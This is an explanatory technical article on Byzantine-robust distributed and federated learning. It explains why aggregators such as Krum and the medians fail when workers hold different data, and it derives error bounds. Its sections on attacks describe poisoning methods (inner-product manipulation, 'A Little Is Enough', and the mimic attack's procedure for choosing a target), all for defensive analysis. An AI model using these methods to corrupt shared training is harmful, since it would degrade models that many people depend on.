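# Data heterogeneity in Byzantine-robust training: why robust aggregation fails, and bucketing, resampling and nearest-neighbour mixing as remedies

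## Distributed training with faulty or malicious workers

Distributed training splits the work of fitting one machine-learning model across many machines. Most are workers, which compute updates on their own share of the data. A central server combines the updates and holds the model. In a data centre, this makes training faster. In federated learning, the workers are the data owners' own devices or institutions, such as phones or hospitals, and the raw data never leave them. These data usually differ from worker to worker, because a phone stores one person's typing and a hospital treats patients from one region.

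The model then depends on machines that nobody has checked. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication channels as reasons why a worker may misbehave, and describes phones and personal computers as especially exposed to coordinated attack. Researchers usually cover all these causes with one worst-case assumption, that a *Byzantine* worker may send anything, through fault or malice. All other workers are honest. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and co-authors about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Below, $n$ is the number of workers, $f$ is the number of Byzantine workers and $\delta = f/n$ is their fraction.

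### One round of training

The model is a vector $\theta$ of $d$ parameters, where $d$ may run to billions. Worker $i$ has a loss $\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$, the average error of the model on that worker's data. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$ is the vector of $d$ numbers that points in the direction in which this loss rises fastest. Distributed gradient descent, in the form given by Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, repeats the following round:

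1. The server sends the current model $\theta_{t-1}$ to all workers.
2. Each honest worker returns its gradient $g_i = \nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_{t-1})$. A Byzantine worker returns any vector it likes.
3. The server combines the $n$ messages into a single vector $R_t$, ordinarily their average.
4. The server takes a small step downhill, $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \gamma R_t$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate.

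The usual threat model assumes a strong attacker. Byzantine workers see what the honest workers send, know the rule the server applies in the third step, and can collude. The server is reliable but has no list of honest workers. Byzantine workers must be a minority ($f < n/2$), since no method can give a guarantee otherwise.

Plain averaging does not survive even one of them. Suppose that $d = 1$, that four honest workers send 1, 2, 3 and 10, and that an attacker who controls the fifth would like the average to be −50:

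- the fifth worker sends $5 \times (-50) - (1+2+3+10) = -266$;
- the server computes $(1+2+3+10-266)/5 = -50$.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single attacker can control any weighted sum of the workers' messages in which all the weights are non-zero. The attacker can always solve for the message that makes the sum equal the value it wants, so a defence has to be non-linear.

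### What the server has to estimate

If the server could identify the honest workers, it would average only their gradients, which gives 4 in the example. A robust aggregator is a rule $F$ that replaces the plain average in the third step. It is meant to approximate this honest mean when the server can't tell which workers are honest.

Allouah and colleagues measure how well a rule does so by a single number. A rule $F$ is *$(f,\kappa)$-robust* if, for all vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and every set $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

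$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the vectors in $S$. In words, the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest inputs, whatever the Byzantine inputs are. The definition runs over every $S$ because any group of $n-f$ workers might be the honest one. The robustness coefficient $\kappa$ belongs to the rule, while the variance belongs to the data, so a rule with a fixed $\kappa$ may err more when honest workers disagree more. If they agree exactly, the rule has to return their common value.

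The coefficient cannot be zero. Let $n-f$ of the inputs be 0 and the other $f$ be 1. The zeros might be the honest group. Their variance is nil, so the rule must output 0. But the honest group might equally consist of all $f$ ones and $n-2f$ of the zeros. Its mean is then $f/(n-f)$ and its variance $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$, and dividing the squared error by this variance gives

$$\kappa \;\ge\; \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

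With 17 workers of whom 4 are Byzantine, no rule can do better than about 0.44.

### Five robust aggregators

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, returns one of the messages unchanged. It picks the message whose nearest neighbours lie closest to it:

$$\mathrm{Krum}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=x_{i^*},\qquad i^*=\arg\min_i\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other messages nearest to $x_i$. The restriction to near neighbours is essential. If the score summed over all messages, two colluding workers could beat it: one sends a vector so remote that it drags the centre of the whole cloud away, and the other sends that centre and wins. Krum requires $2f+2<n$. It compares every pair of messages, at a cost of order $n^2(d+\log n)$. In the example each score uses two neighbours. Message 2 scores $1+1=2$, messages 1 and 3 score 5 each, and Krum returns 2.

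The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all messages:

$$\mathrm{GM}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\arg\min_{v}\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert v-x_i\rVert.$$

With squared distances, the same formula would yield the plain average. Because the distances are not squared, a message a million units away pulls on $v$ no harder than one that is one unit away. As *FedReFT* (2025) notes, the minimiser generally has no closed form, so implementations approximate it with Weiszfeld's algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly computes a weighted average of the messages, giving each $x_i$ the weight $1/\max(\varepsilon,\lVert v-x_i\rVert)$, where a small $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each pass takes on the order of $dn$ operations, and a few passes are usually enough; *FedSECA* (2024) uses three.

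Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, brought the geometric median to federated learning under the name RFA, which much of the literature still uses. Their version computes the median through a cryptographic protocol that hides individual messages from the server, whereas later papers let the server see the messages and compute the median itself. Workers take part in the cryptographic computation, and fully Byzantine workers could cheat during it as well, so Pillutla and colleagues exclude them from their threat model.

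The coordinate-wise median, which Yin and colleagues analysed for distributed gradient descent, treats each of the $d$ coordinates separately:

$$\mathrm{CM}(x_1,\dots,x_n)_k=\mathrm{median}(x_{1,k},\dots,x_{n,k}).$$

Computing the coordinate-wise median takes on the order of $dn$ operations. Its coordinates may come from different workers, so the result may not resemble any worker's message. In one dimension, both medians reduce to the ordinary median, which is 2 in the example.

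The trimmed mean also works coordinate by coordinate. It sorts the $n$ values, drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages what remains:

$$\mathrm{TM}(x_1,\dots,x_n)_k=\frac{x_{(f+1),k}+x_{(f+2),k}+\cdots+x_{(n-f),k}}{n-2f},$$

where $x_{(j),k}$ is the $j$-th smallest value in coordinate $k$. Sorting brings the cost to order $dn\log n$. In the example the rule discards −266 and, at the other end, the honest 10; the average of 1, 2 and 3 is again 2.

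Centred clipping, from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, throws nothing away. It starts from a guess $v$ of the honest mean, by default the aggregate of the previous round, and shortens every message's deviation from that guess to a length of at most $\tau$ before averaging:

$$\mathrm{CC}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i-v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i-v\rVert}\Big).$$

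One worker can thus move the result by at most $\tau/n$, and all Byzantine workers together by at most $\delta\tau$. The step takes on the order of $dn$ operations, and by default there is one step per round. With $v=4$ and $\tau=3$, the deviations −3, −2, −1, 6 and −270 in the example become −3, −2, −1, 3 and −3. Their average is −1.2, so the output is $4-1.2=2.8$.

Choosing $\tau$ is difficult because a suitable radius depends on how far apart the honest messages are. A single clipping step with a fixed radius is also not $(f,\kappa)$-robust, because if all honest workers send the same vector and $v$ lies elsewhere, the step does not land exactly on that vector. Karimireddy and colleagues instead proved that, for $\delta\le 0.1$ and a good enough starting guess, the expected squared error is at most $4000\,\delta\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between two honest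 messages. They did not try to optimise the constant.

Allouah and colleagues derived explicit coefficients for the other four rules. Their variant of Krum ignores the $f$ farthest messages instead of $f+1$. The last two columns below show the values of their formulas for 17 workers.

| Aggregator | Order of computing cost | Proved $\kappa$ | $n=17$, $f=1$ | $n=17$, $f=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $dn\log n$ | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 0.43 | 3.9 |
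| Krum | $n^2(d+\log n)$ | $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Geometric median | $dn$ per pass | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $dn$ | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Lower limit for any rule | | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.07 | 0.44 |

The trimmed mean's coefficient shrinks towards zero as Byzantine workers become rare, but the coefficients of Krum and the two medians stay above 4 or 6, depending on the rule, even with a single Byzantine worker among thousands. These are worst-case figures, and the error in a particular round can be much smaller. In the example, an output of 2 gives a squared error of 4 against an honest variance of 12.5, a ratio of 0.32.

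### Sampling noise and heterogeneity

Everything now turns on the variance of the honest messages, which has two sources. In practice a worker seldom computes the gradient on all its data. It draws a random sample, a mini-batch, and returns the gradient $g_i$ on that sample. The distance of this message from the honest mean gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}$, where $\mathcal H$ is the set of honest workers, splits in two:

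$$g_i-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}=\underbrace{(g_i-\nabla\mathcal{L}_i)}_{\text{sampling noise}}+\underbrace{(\nabla\mathcal{L}_i-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H})}_{\text{heterogeneity}}.$$

Sampling noise is zero on average and has some variance, at most $\sigma^2$. A batch that is $b$ times as large divides this variance by about $b$. The second part has nothing to do with sampling. It exists because worker $i$ holds different data from the others, and it would remain if every worker used its whole dataset in every round. The standard assumption is that a number $G$ bounds it for every model $\theta$:

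$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\rVert^2\le G^2.$$

If the four honest values in the example are full gradients, $G^2$ is at least 12.5. When all honest workers have the same loss function, $G$ can be zero.

Worker momentum is a second remedy for sampling noise. Instead of its latest gradient, each worker sends a running average of its gradients,

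$$m_i^{t}=\beta\,m_i^{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_i^{t},$$

which averages over roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds. The 2021 paper by Karimireddy and colleagues gives the reason for this detour. Even when all workers draw from the same data, an attacker can hide a small push inside the sampling noise and repeat it round after round. No single round looks suspicious, but the pushes add up. The paper contains a proof that a large class of methods, among them every rule that looks only at the current round, can be held at an error of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the least curvature of the loss. With momentum the honest workers' noise, which is independent from round to round, largely cancels, while the attacker's steady push does not and becomes easier to spot.

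Momentum leaves heterogeneity where it was, for a worker with unusual data has an unusual gradient in every round, and averaging over rounds preserves it. Allouah and colleagues put numbers on this. The expected variance of the honest workers' momentum vectors is at most

$$3\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\Big(1+\frac{1}{n-f}\Big)\sigma^2+3G^2.$$

If we ignore the bracket, which is close to 1, the factor in front of $\sigma^2$ is about 0.16 at $\beta=0.9$ and about 0.015 at $\beta=0.99$. The $G^2$ term does not contain $\beta$, so momentum does not reduce it. (Its factor of 3 comes from how the proof splits the sum, not from momentum.) Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, point out that larger batches do not make the gradients more similar either when each worker holds different classes. The aggregator must therefore handle heterogeneity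 by itself, and no method can remove all of the resulting error.

### How experiments imitate heterogeneity and attacks

Most experiments in this field train image classifiers on public datasets such as MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), which have ten classes each. These datasets are not divided among workers, so experimenters have to create the heterogeneity. In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues sort MNIST by label and split it into consecutive equal parts, one for each honest worker. Allouah and colleagues instead draw random proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how unevenly the classes are distributed across workers. A smaller $\alpha$ makes it more likely that a worker holds a single class. They call $\alpha=0.1$ extreme heterogeneity, $\alpha=1$ moderate and $\alpha=10$ low.

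Four attacks recur in these experiments:

- *Sign flipping*, or *bit flipping*: the Byzantine workers send the negative of the true gradient.
- *Label flipping*: they compute a gradient in the normal way but on false labels, with class $y$ turned into $9-y$.
- *Inner-product manipulation*, or "Fall of Empires": they send $-\varepsilon$ times the honest mean, with $\varepsilon$ setting the strength.
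- *A Little Is Enough* (ALIE): they send the honest mean shifted by $z$ standard deviations in every coordinate.

The first two can also arise by accident, from broken hardware or bad data. The other two specifically target robust aggregators. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) observe that an aggregate can lie close to the honest mean and still point the wrong way. In their example, the honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with mean 0.1, and the forged ones are −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is only 0.2 from the honest mean but has the wrong sign, so the server steps uphill. The risk grows towards the end of training, when the true gradient is small and a modest error is enough to reverse it. They use large forged vectors against the coordinate-wise median and small ones against Krum, close enough to the honest messages for Krum to select them.

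*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far a forged value can be from the honest mean before a median-like rule rejects it. With 50 workers, 24 of them corrupt, the attacker needs only two honest workers to send values farther from the mean in the same direction, because the median then falls on the forged value. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, this allows a shift of $z=1.75$ standard deviations in every coordinate. Heterogeneity increases the spread of the honest messages, so it allows the attacker a larger shift.

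Attacks with the same name can differ in strength. In every round, Allouah and colleagues search a range of strengths for ALIE and inner-product manipulation and use the one that drives the server's aggregate farthest from the honest mean, so their versions are harsher than those with a constant $\varepsilon$ or $z$. They also test a fifth attack, mimic, in which the Byzantine workers copy an honest worker.

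## Why robust aggregators fail when workers hold different data

Krum and the two medians all return a point from the middle of the messages. When every honest worker draws from the same data, this point is a sensible estimate of the honest mean, because the honest messages cluster around that mean. When workers hold different data, the messages may form several clusters, or one large cluster with a long tail. The mean can then fall in a gap where no worker's message lies, so a rule that returns a typical message estimates it poorly.

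### A mean that no worker sends

In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues illustrate the problem with an odd number of workers that alternately hold +1 and −1. Take 21 workers, all honest, of whom eleven send +1 and ten send −1. The mean is $1/21$, or about 0.05. Both medians are +1. Krum with $f=0$ compares each message with its 19 nearest neighbours:

- a message of +1 has ten neighbours at distance 0 and nine at squared distance 4, a score of 36;
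- a message of −1 has nine neighbours at distance 0 and ten at squared distance 4, a score of 40.

Krum therefore also returns +1. If one worker switches from +1 to −1, the mean moves only from 0.05 to −0.05, but all three rules jump from +1 to −1.

Adding workers does not help. In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues use a random version of the example, where an odd number of workers each draw +1 or −1 with equal probability. The rules still return +1 or −1 however many workers there are, although the average approaches 0 as the number of workers grows.

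The trimmed mean and centred clipping work well on the same 21 messages because they average many of them. With $f=4$, trimming leaves seven messages of +1 and six of −1, whose average is $1/13$, or about 0.08. When centred clipping starts from $v=0$, every deviation has length 1, so it returns the exact mean if $\tau\ge1$ and a fraction of it otherwise.

If a worker with value $a$ has the loss $(\theta-a)^2/2$, its gradient is $\theta-a$. The median of the 21 gradients is then always $\theta-1$, so training with the median ends at $\theta=1$. There, eleven workers have zero loss and the other ten have a loss of 2 each. The average loss is 0.95, nearly twice the 0.50 that plain averaging reaches.

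A skewed distribution is enough to cause this kind of failure, even without two clusters. *Learning from History* gives the density $3/x^4$ for $x\ge1$, which has a single peak, a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. The gap between the mean and median does not shrink with more samples. A similar tail arises when a few workers hold rare data and send unusually large gradients. The paper also proves a theorem that covers both kinds of example. On some simple convex problems with bounded noise, ordinary distributed training reaches the optimum, but training with Krum or either median does not, for any number of workers and even when none are Byzantine.

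Karimireddy and colleagues trace the weakness to the rules' origin in classical robust statistics, which mainly focused on how large a share of inputs could be corrupted before an estimator's output became unbounded. In the examples above, the output stays within the range of the honest messages, so the rules do not fail by that standard.

With many dimensions, the geometric median need not coincide with any message. *SpectralKrum* (2025), a paper on a variant of Krum, describes it as a compromise point that may match no worker's direction of descent when the honest updates form several clusters. If more than half of the messages coincide, however, both medians return exactly that message, wherever the others are. The geometric median does so because it minimises the total distance to all messages. Moving a distance $\varepsilon$ away from the majority's position adds $\varepsilon$ to the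 distance from each majority message and reduces the distance from each of the others by at most $\varepsilon$, so the total increases. Data in which one class is very common come close to this situation.

### Failure with no attacker present

In an experiment of this kind in the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues removed images from MNIST so that each successive class had about half as many as the one before, and the largest had about 500 times as many as the smallest. They then split the images among the workers in label order, as in their other MNIST experiments, so about half of the workers held only the most common class, and about a quarter held only the second most common. No workers attacked, and training ran for 4,500 rounds without momentum, with each worker computing its gradient on 32 images per round. The table shows the mean test accuracy in per cent, with the standard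 deviation over three runs. In the "iid" column (independent and identically distributed), all workers draw from the same mixture of classes.

| Aggregator | iid | Split by class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |
| Krum | 98.0 ± 0.3 | 89.9 ± 4.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 ± 0.2 | 80.4 ± 0.1 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 ± 0.1 | 82.6 ± 0.8 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 98.8 ± 0.1 |

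The test images were as unevenly distributed as the training images, so a model could reach 80% accuracy while getting the rarer classes wrong. A model that classifies only the two most common classes correctly scores about 75%, and one that does so for the top three scores about 87.5%. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore interpreted the results as a sign that the models had learned only the two or three most common classes.

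The description of the experiment is unclear on two points. The main text gives 20 workers and the appendix 24, which hardly matters for the conclusion. The appendix can also be read to mean that the iid runs used balanced classes, although the caption of the results describes the data as imbalanced. If so, the two columns differ in class balance as well as in how the data were split, and some of the drop could come from imbalance alone. But imbalance cannot have made the task itself much harder, since plain averaging does equally well in both columns.

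The earlier paper, *Learning from History*, shows that class imbalance can make some robust aggregators fail even without heterogeneity. Karimireddy and colleagues shuffled a similarly thinned MNIST before distributing it to 16 workers, but let each worker use only one image per round. Krum and the medians stopped at about 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common classes, while trimmed mean and centred clipping exceeded it. A gradient on one image represents one class, so each worker in effect held a single class for that round. A larger batch fixes this when the data are shuffled, because it mixes the classes, but not when each worker holds different classes.

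According to Karimireddy and colleagues, an aggregator for heterogeneous data must therefore pick each honest worker about equally often, not just pick an honest one. They recorded Krum's choices in a run with 20 workers, including a few Byzantine workers that trained on flipped labels, and found that Krum chose a Byzantine worker almost every time. The Byzantine workers had access to the whole training set, whereas each honest worker had only its own slice. The Byzantine gradients were therefore probably more alike, and nearer the centre, than those of honest workers with one or two classes each, which would lead Krum to treat honest workers as outliers.

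Centred clipping probably did well because its radius was large. The experiment used $\tau=10$, and if honest gradients are shorter than that, the rule leaves them unchanged and amounts to a plain average. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) proves, however, that centred clipping is equivalent to the Huber aggregator, a classical estimator, and that outliers can bias both. A clipped message still contributes a vector of length $\tau$, so many outliers on the same side shift the result. According to the paper, both rules fail when heterogeneity is high and outliers make up a substantial fraction of the messages.

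### The mimic attack

Because uneven data can mislead an aggregator even without an attacker, an attacker can try to make balanced data look unbalanced. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed for this purpose, all Byzantine workers copy the message of one honest worker. The server then receives only genuine gradients, but the copied worker's gradient is overrepresented.

A filter that judges messages by their content cannot remove the copies without also removing the honest original. The server could look for exact duplicates, but it would not know which one was the original, and Byzantine workers could evade the check by adding a little noise. Honest workers with similar data also send similar messages, so the server cannot treat similarity as proof of copying.

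Any honest worker can serve as the target, but some do more damage than others. The attackers look for one at the edge of the cloud of honest messages, in the direction in which that cloud is widest:

1. For about one pass over the training data, they observe the honest messages $x_i^t$, where $t$ is the round, and compute their overall mean $\mu$.
2. They find the direction of greatest variance, the unit vector
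$$z=\arg\max_{\lVert z\rVert=1}\;\sum_t\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\big(z^\top(x_i^t-\mu)\big)^2.$$
3. They choose the worker whose messages lie farthest along this direction in total,
$$i_\star=\arg\max_{i\in\mathcal H}\Big|\sum_t z^\top x_i^t\Big|,$$
and send copies of its messages from then on.

Computing the second step directly would require a matrix with $d^2$ entries, which is infeasible for a neural network. The implementation instead uses Oja's method from 1982, which keeps a running estimate of $z$ and corrects it in each round with the new messages, so the attackers only handle vectors of length $d$. This also lets them choose again in every later round, taking the honest worker whose current message has the largest component along $z$.

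When all workers have the same data distribution, the direction in which their updates vary most reflects little more than sampling noise, and a different worker will be at the extreme in the next round. With heterogeneous data, that direction reflects real differences between workers, so copying one of them distorts the mixture in the same way round after round.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with its usual balanced classes and 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. They trained for 600 rounds, again without momentum. This shorter run is probably why even the best figures stay near 93%.

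| Aggregator | iid | Split by class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2 ± 0.2 | 92.7 ± 0.3 |
| Krum | 90.4 ± 0.3 | 37.3 ± 6.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8 ± 0.1 | 64.3 ± 3.7 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 ± 0.3 | 78.9 ± 9.3 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 ± 0.2 | 91.5 ± 0.1 |

With 20 honest workers and ten classes, about two workers hold each class. If five Byzantine workers copy a message from one class, that class has about seven messages, while every other class has about two. These seven form by far the largest cluster, though not a majority, and Krum scores a message by how many others lie close to it.

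Plain averaging comes out best or equal best in both columns, although a single hostile message can destroy it. The mimic attack happens to be one that it handles well. If $\bar x$ is the honest mean and $x_\star$ the copied message, the average becomes

$$\tfrac{20}{25}\,\bar x+\tfrac{5}{25}\,x_\star=\bar x+0.2\,(x_\star-\bar x).$$

The copied worker's weight rises from 5% to 24%, and the other 19 honest workers keep 4% each, so every honest worker still contributes. Krum, by contrast, returns one message and gives every other worker a weight of zero for that round.

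A simulation in the appendix of the bucketing paper measures this effect without training a model. Each honest worker sends a vector whose coordinates are independently +1 or −1, and the Byzantine workers all copy one of these vectors. Krum's squared error is then about as large as the honest variance, because it outputs a single message, and any message's squared distance from the mean is about that large. With a fifth of the workers Byzantine, the formula above gives the plain average a squared error of about $0.2^2=4\%$ of the variance. Karimireddy and colleagues found that Krum and both medians had larger errors than the plain average across the settings they simulated, though the geometric median had a slightly smaller error than the other two.

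### How large the error must be

The coefficients $\kappa$ that Allouah and colleagues proved for the standard rules are upper bounds, so a rule could do much better than its guarantee. Showing that it doesn't requires inputs that force a large error. The zeros and ones of the previous section do this for every rule and give $\kappa\ge f/(n-2f)$, a lower bound that approaches zero as Byzantine workers become rare. For Krum and the two medians, Allouah and colleagues proved a lower bound that does not approach zero, using the ±1 example with an attacker added.

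Suppose that $n-f$ is even, that half of the honest workers send −1 and half send +1, and that all $f$ Byzantine workers send +1. Then:

- the honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1;
- a strict majority of the $n$ messages equals +1, so Krum and both medians return +1;
- the squared error is 1, and hence $\kappa\ge1$.

One Byzantine worker is enough for this, whether there are three workers or 1,000,001. If $n-f$ is odd, the honest mean is $1/(n-f)$ instead of 0, and the same calculation gives $\kappa\ge1-2/(n-f+1)$. This bound is never below one third and approaches 1 as the number of workers grows.

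A ratio of 1 is a poor result. A server that could identify the honest workers would achieve it by using the message of just one of them, chosen at random, because the expected squared distance of that message from the honest mean is the honest variance. In the worst case, Krum and the medians do no better than this, even though hundreds of honest workers may have sent useful messages.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, sharpened the picture for larger $f$. They define the coefficient of a rule as the smallest $\kappa$ for which the guarantee holds, so that it is a single number that can be bounded from both sides. Their bad case for Krum turns the honest majority into a minority. With 17 workers and $f=4$, let eight honest workers send 1, five honest workers send 0, and the four Byzantine workers send 0 as well. The zeros now lead by nine to eight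 and Krum returns 0, but the honest mean is $8/13$. Dividing the squared error by the honest variance gives 1.6. In general, for odd $n$,

$$\kappa\ge\frac{n-1}{n-2f+1}.$$

Both medians also return the majority value on these inputs, so the same limit applies to them. Bareilles and colleagues lowered the constant in Krum's upper bound from 6 to $(\sqrt2+1)^2\approx5.8$.

They also analysed MultiKrum, which averages the $m$ messages with the best Krum scores instead of returning only the best one. Practitioners tend to prefer it to Krum, but it had no proof of robustness until then. The table below compares these limits with the earlier ones for 17 workers. Each cell gives the range in which the true coefficient must lie.

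| Aggregator | $n=17$, $f=1$ | $n=17$, $f=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.07 to 0.43 | 0.44 to 3.9 |
| MultiKrum, $m=n-f$ | 0.27 to 2.0 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 1.0 to 4.6 | 1.6 to 8.3 |
| Krum | 1.0 to 6.2 | 1.6 to 8.4 |

The ranges are wide, and with four Byzantine workers they overlap too much to rank the rules. Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and the two medians as an open problem. With one Byzantine worker, the trimmed mean is clearly better than Krum and the medians. Its advantage grows with $n$ because its coefficient is of order $f/n$ when $f$ stays a fixed distance below half of the workers, which is the same order as the limit for any rule.

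The proof by Allouah and colleagues shows where the advantage comes from. In each coordinate, the trimmed mean averages the middle $n-2f$ values, whereas the target is the mean of the $n-f$ honest ones. These two sets differ in at most $3f$ values, because at most $f$ Byzantine values remain after trimming and at most $2f$ honest values are removed. A remaining Byzantine value cannot be extreme, because the rule has discarded honest values both above and below it, and one of these lies at least as far from the honest mean. The error is thus a sum of at most $3f$ deviations of limited size, divided by $n-2f$, and it becomes small when $f$ is small. On the inputs that give Krum a ratio of 1.6, the trimmed mean averages four ones and five zeros, and its ratio is 0.12.

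### Why the trimmed mean still does badly in practice

The trimmed mean was not the best choice for heterogeneous data in experiments by Allouah and colleagues, although it ranks first by this measure. They trained on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and extreme heterogeneity ($\alpha=0.1$). Without Byzantine workers, plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy. With the trimmed mean, the highest accuracy at any point in training was 89.8% under the mimic attack, 76.2% under ALIE, 70.0% under inner-product manipulation, 36.9% under label flipping and 27.5% under sign flipping. The geometric median's worst result in the same five tests was 57.9%, even though its proved coefficient is about twice as large.

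Part of the explanation is that "order $f/n$" describes what happens when Byzantine workers are rare. When four out of 17 workers are Byzantine, nearly a quarter, the proved coefficient of 3.9 permits a squared error almost four times the honest variance. Allouah and colleagues suspect that the worst-case definition is too coarse, and that an average-case analysis would come closer to what they observed.

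Improving $\kappa$ would not remove another difficulty. The coefficient measures the error relative to the variance of the honest messages, but whether a training step helps depends on the size of the error relative to the honest mean. With heterogeneous data, the variance can be far larger than the squared mean.

A single weight in the last layer of a digit classifier, connecting some feature of the image to the class "7", is enough to show this. With the usual cross-entropy loss, one image contributes $(p-y)h$ to the weight's gradient, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to "7", $y$ is 1 for a seven and 0 for any other digit, and $h$ is the strength of the feature in the image. Suppose the model is untrained, so $p=0.1$, and the feature is typical of sevens, with $h=1$ for sevens and $h=0.2$ for all other digits. Of 20 honest workers, two hold only sevens and the other 18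 hold none.

- The two workers with sevens send $(0.1-1)\times1=-0.9$.
- The other 18 send $0.1\times0.2=0.02$.
- The honest mean is $(2\times(-0.9)+18\times0.02)/20=-0.072$, so the server ought to raise the weight.

Suppose five Byzantine workers copy one of the 18. The trimmed mean discards the five largest of the 25 values and the five smallest, which include both values of −0.9. The remaining 15 values are all 0.02, so the server wrongly lowers the weight. The coordinate-wise median is also 0.02 and leads to the same error. The workers with other digits correctly report that their images are not sevens, but both aggregators ignore the −0.9 values, which are the only evidence of what a seven looks like.

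Measured by $\kappa$, this is a good result. The squared error is 0.0085 and the honest variance is 0.076, a ratio of one ninth. The general lower limit for 25 workers and $f=5$ is one third, so even a rule with the best possible coefficient would be allowed an error of this size. The squared mean, however, is only 0.0052. An aggregate is certain to point in roughly the right direction only if its error is shorter than the honest mean itself, and a guarantee in terms of $\kappa$ ensures this only when

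$$\kappa\cdot(\text{honest variance})<\lVert\text{honest mean}\rVert^2.$$

Coordinate-wise trimming makes such losses likely because it discards $2f$ values in every coordinate, whether or not any of them is hostile. *SpectralKrum* argues that, on heterogeneous data, ordinary variation between honest workers already comes close to the rejection threshold of coordinate-wise rules in general, which leaves little margin for filtering out attacks. The geometric median weighs whole messages instead, so a worker with rare data counts for less but keeps some influence on every coordinate. This may be why the geometric median held up better than its coefficient would suggest.

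## From aggregation error to training error, and the limit no method can pass

A robust aggregator makes an error in every round, but the combined effect of these errors stays bounded over the hundreds or thousands of rounds of training. Far from a good solution, the honest mean gradient is large, so an error of bounded size cannot reverse the step. Near the solution, the honest mean shrinks but the workers' gradients still differ, so the steps become unreliable. Training therefore stalls at a distance from the optimum that depends on $\kappa$ and $G$.

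### Where robust gradient descent stalls

Suppose that workers send full gradients, so that there is no sampling noise, and that the average honest loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}$ is *L-smooth*: moving the model by some distance changes the gradient by at most $L$ times that distance. The loss after a step can then exceed its linear prediction by at most $L/2$ times the squared length of the step. With the learning rate $\gamma=1/L$, the step is $-R_t/L$. Write $\bar g_t$ for the honest mean gradient at the model $\theta_{t-1}$. The change in the loss is then at most

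$$-\frac1L\,\bar g_t^{\top}R_t+\frac1{2L}\lVert R_t\rVert^2\;=\;\frac1{2L}\Big(\lVert R_t-\bar g_t\rVert^2-\lVert\bar g_t\rVert^2\Big).$$

The loss is thus certain to fall whenever the aggregation error is shorter than the honest mean gradient. For an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule the squared error is at most $\kappa G^2$. Rearranging and averaging over $T$ rounds makes the intermediate losses cancel, which leaves

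$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(\theta_{t-1})\rVert^2\;\le\;\kappa G^2+\frac{2L\,\Delta}{T},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible one. The second term vanishes with more rounds and the first does not.

At least one model from the run must be as good as this average, but the server cannot tell which because it has no access to the true gradients. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues return the model whose aggregate had the smallest norm. Their theorem bounds that model's squared gradient norm by $4\kappa G^2+4L\Delta/T$. However, the last line of the printed proof treats the norms of the aggregate and the true gradient as equal, when they can differ by up to $\sqrt\kappa\,G$. Correcting this raises the coefficient of $\kappa G^2$ from 4 to 9 in long runs. The bound is still of order $\kappa G^2$, and a model picked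 at random from the run meets the original average bound in expectation.

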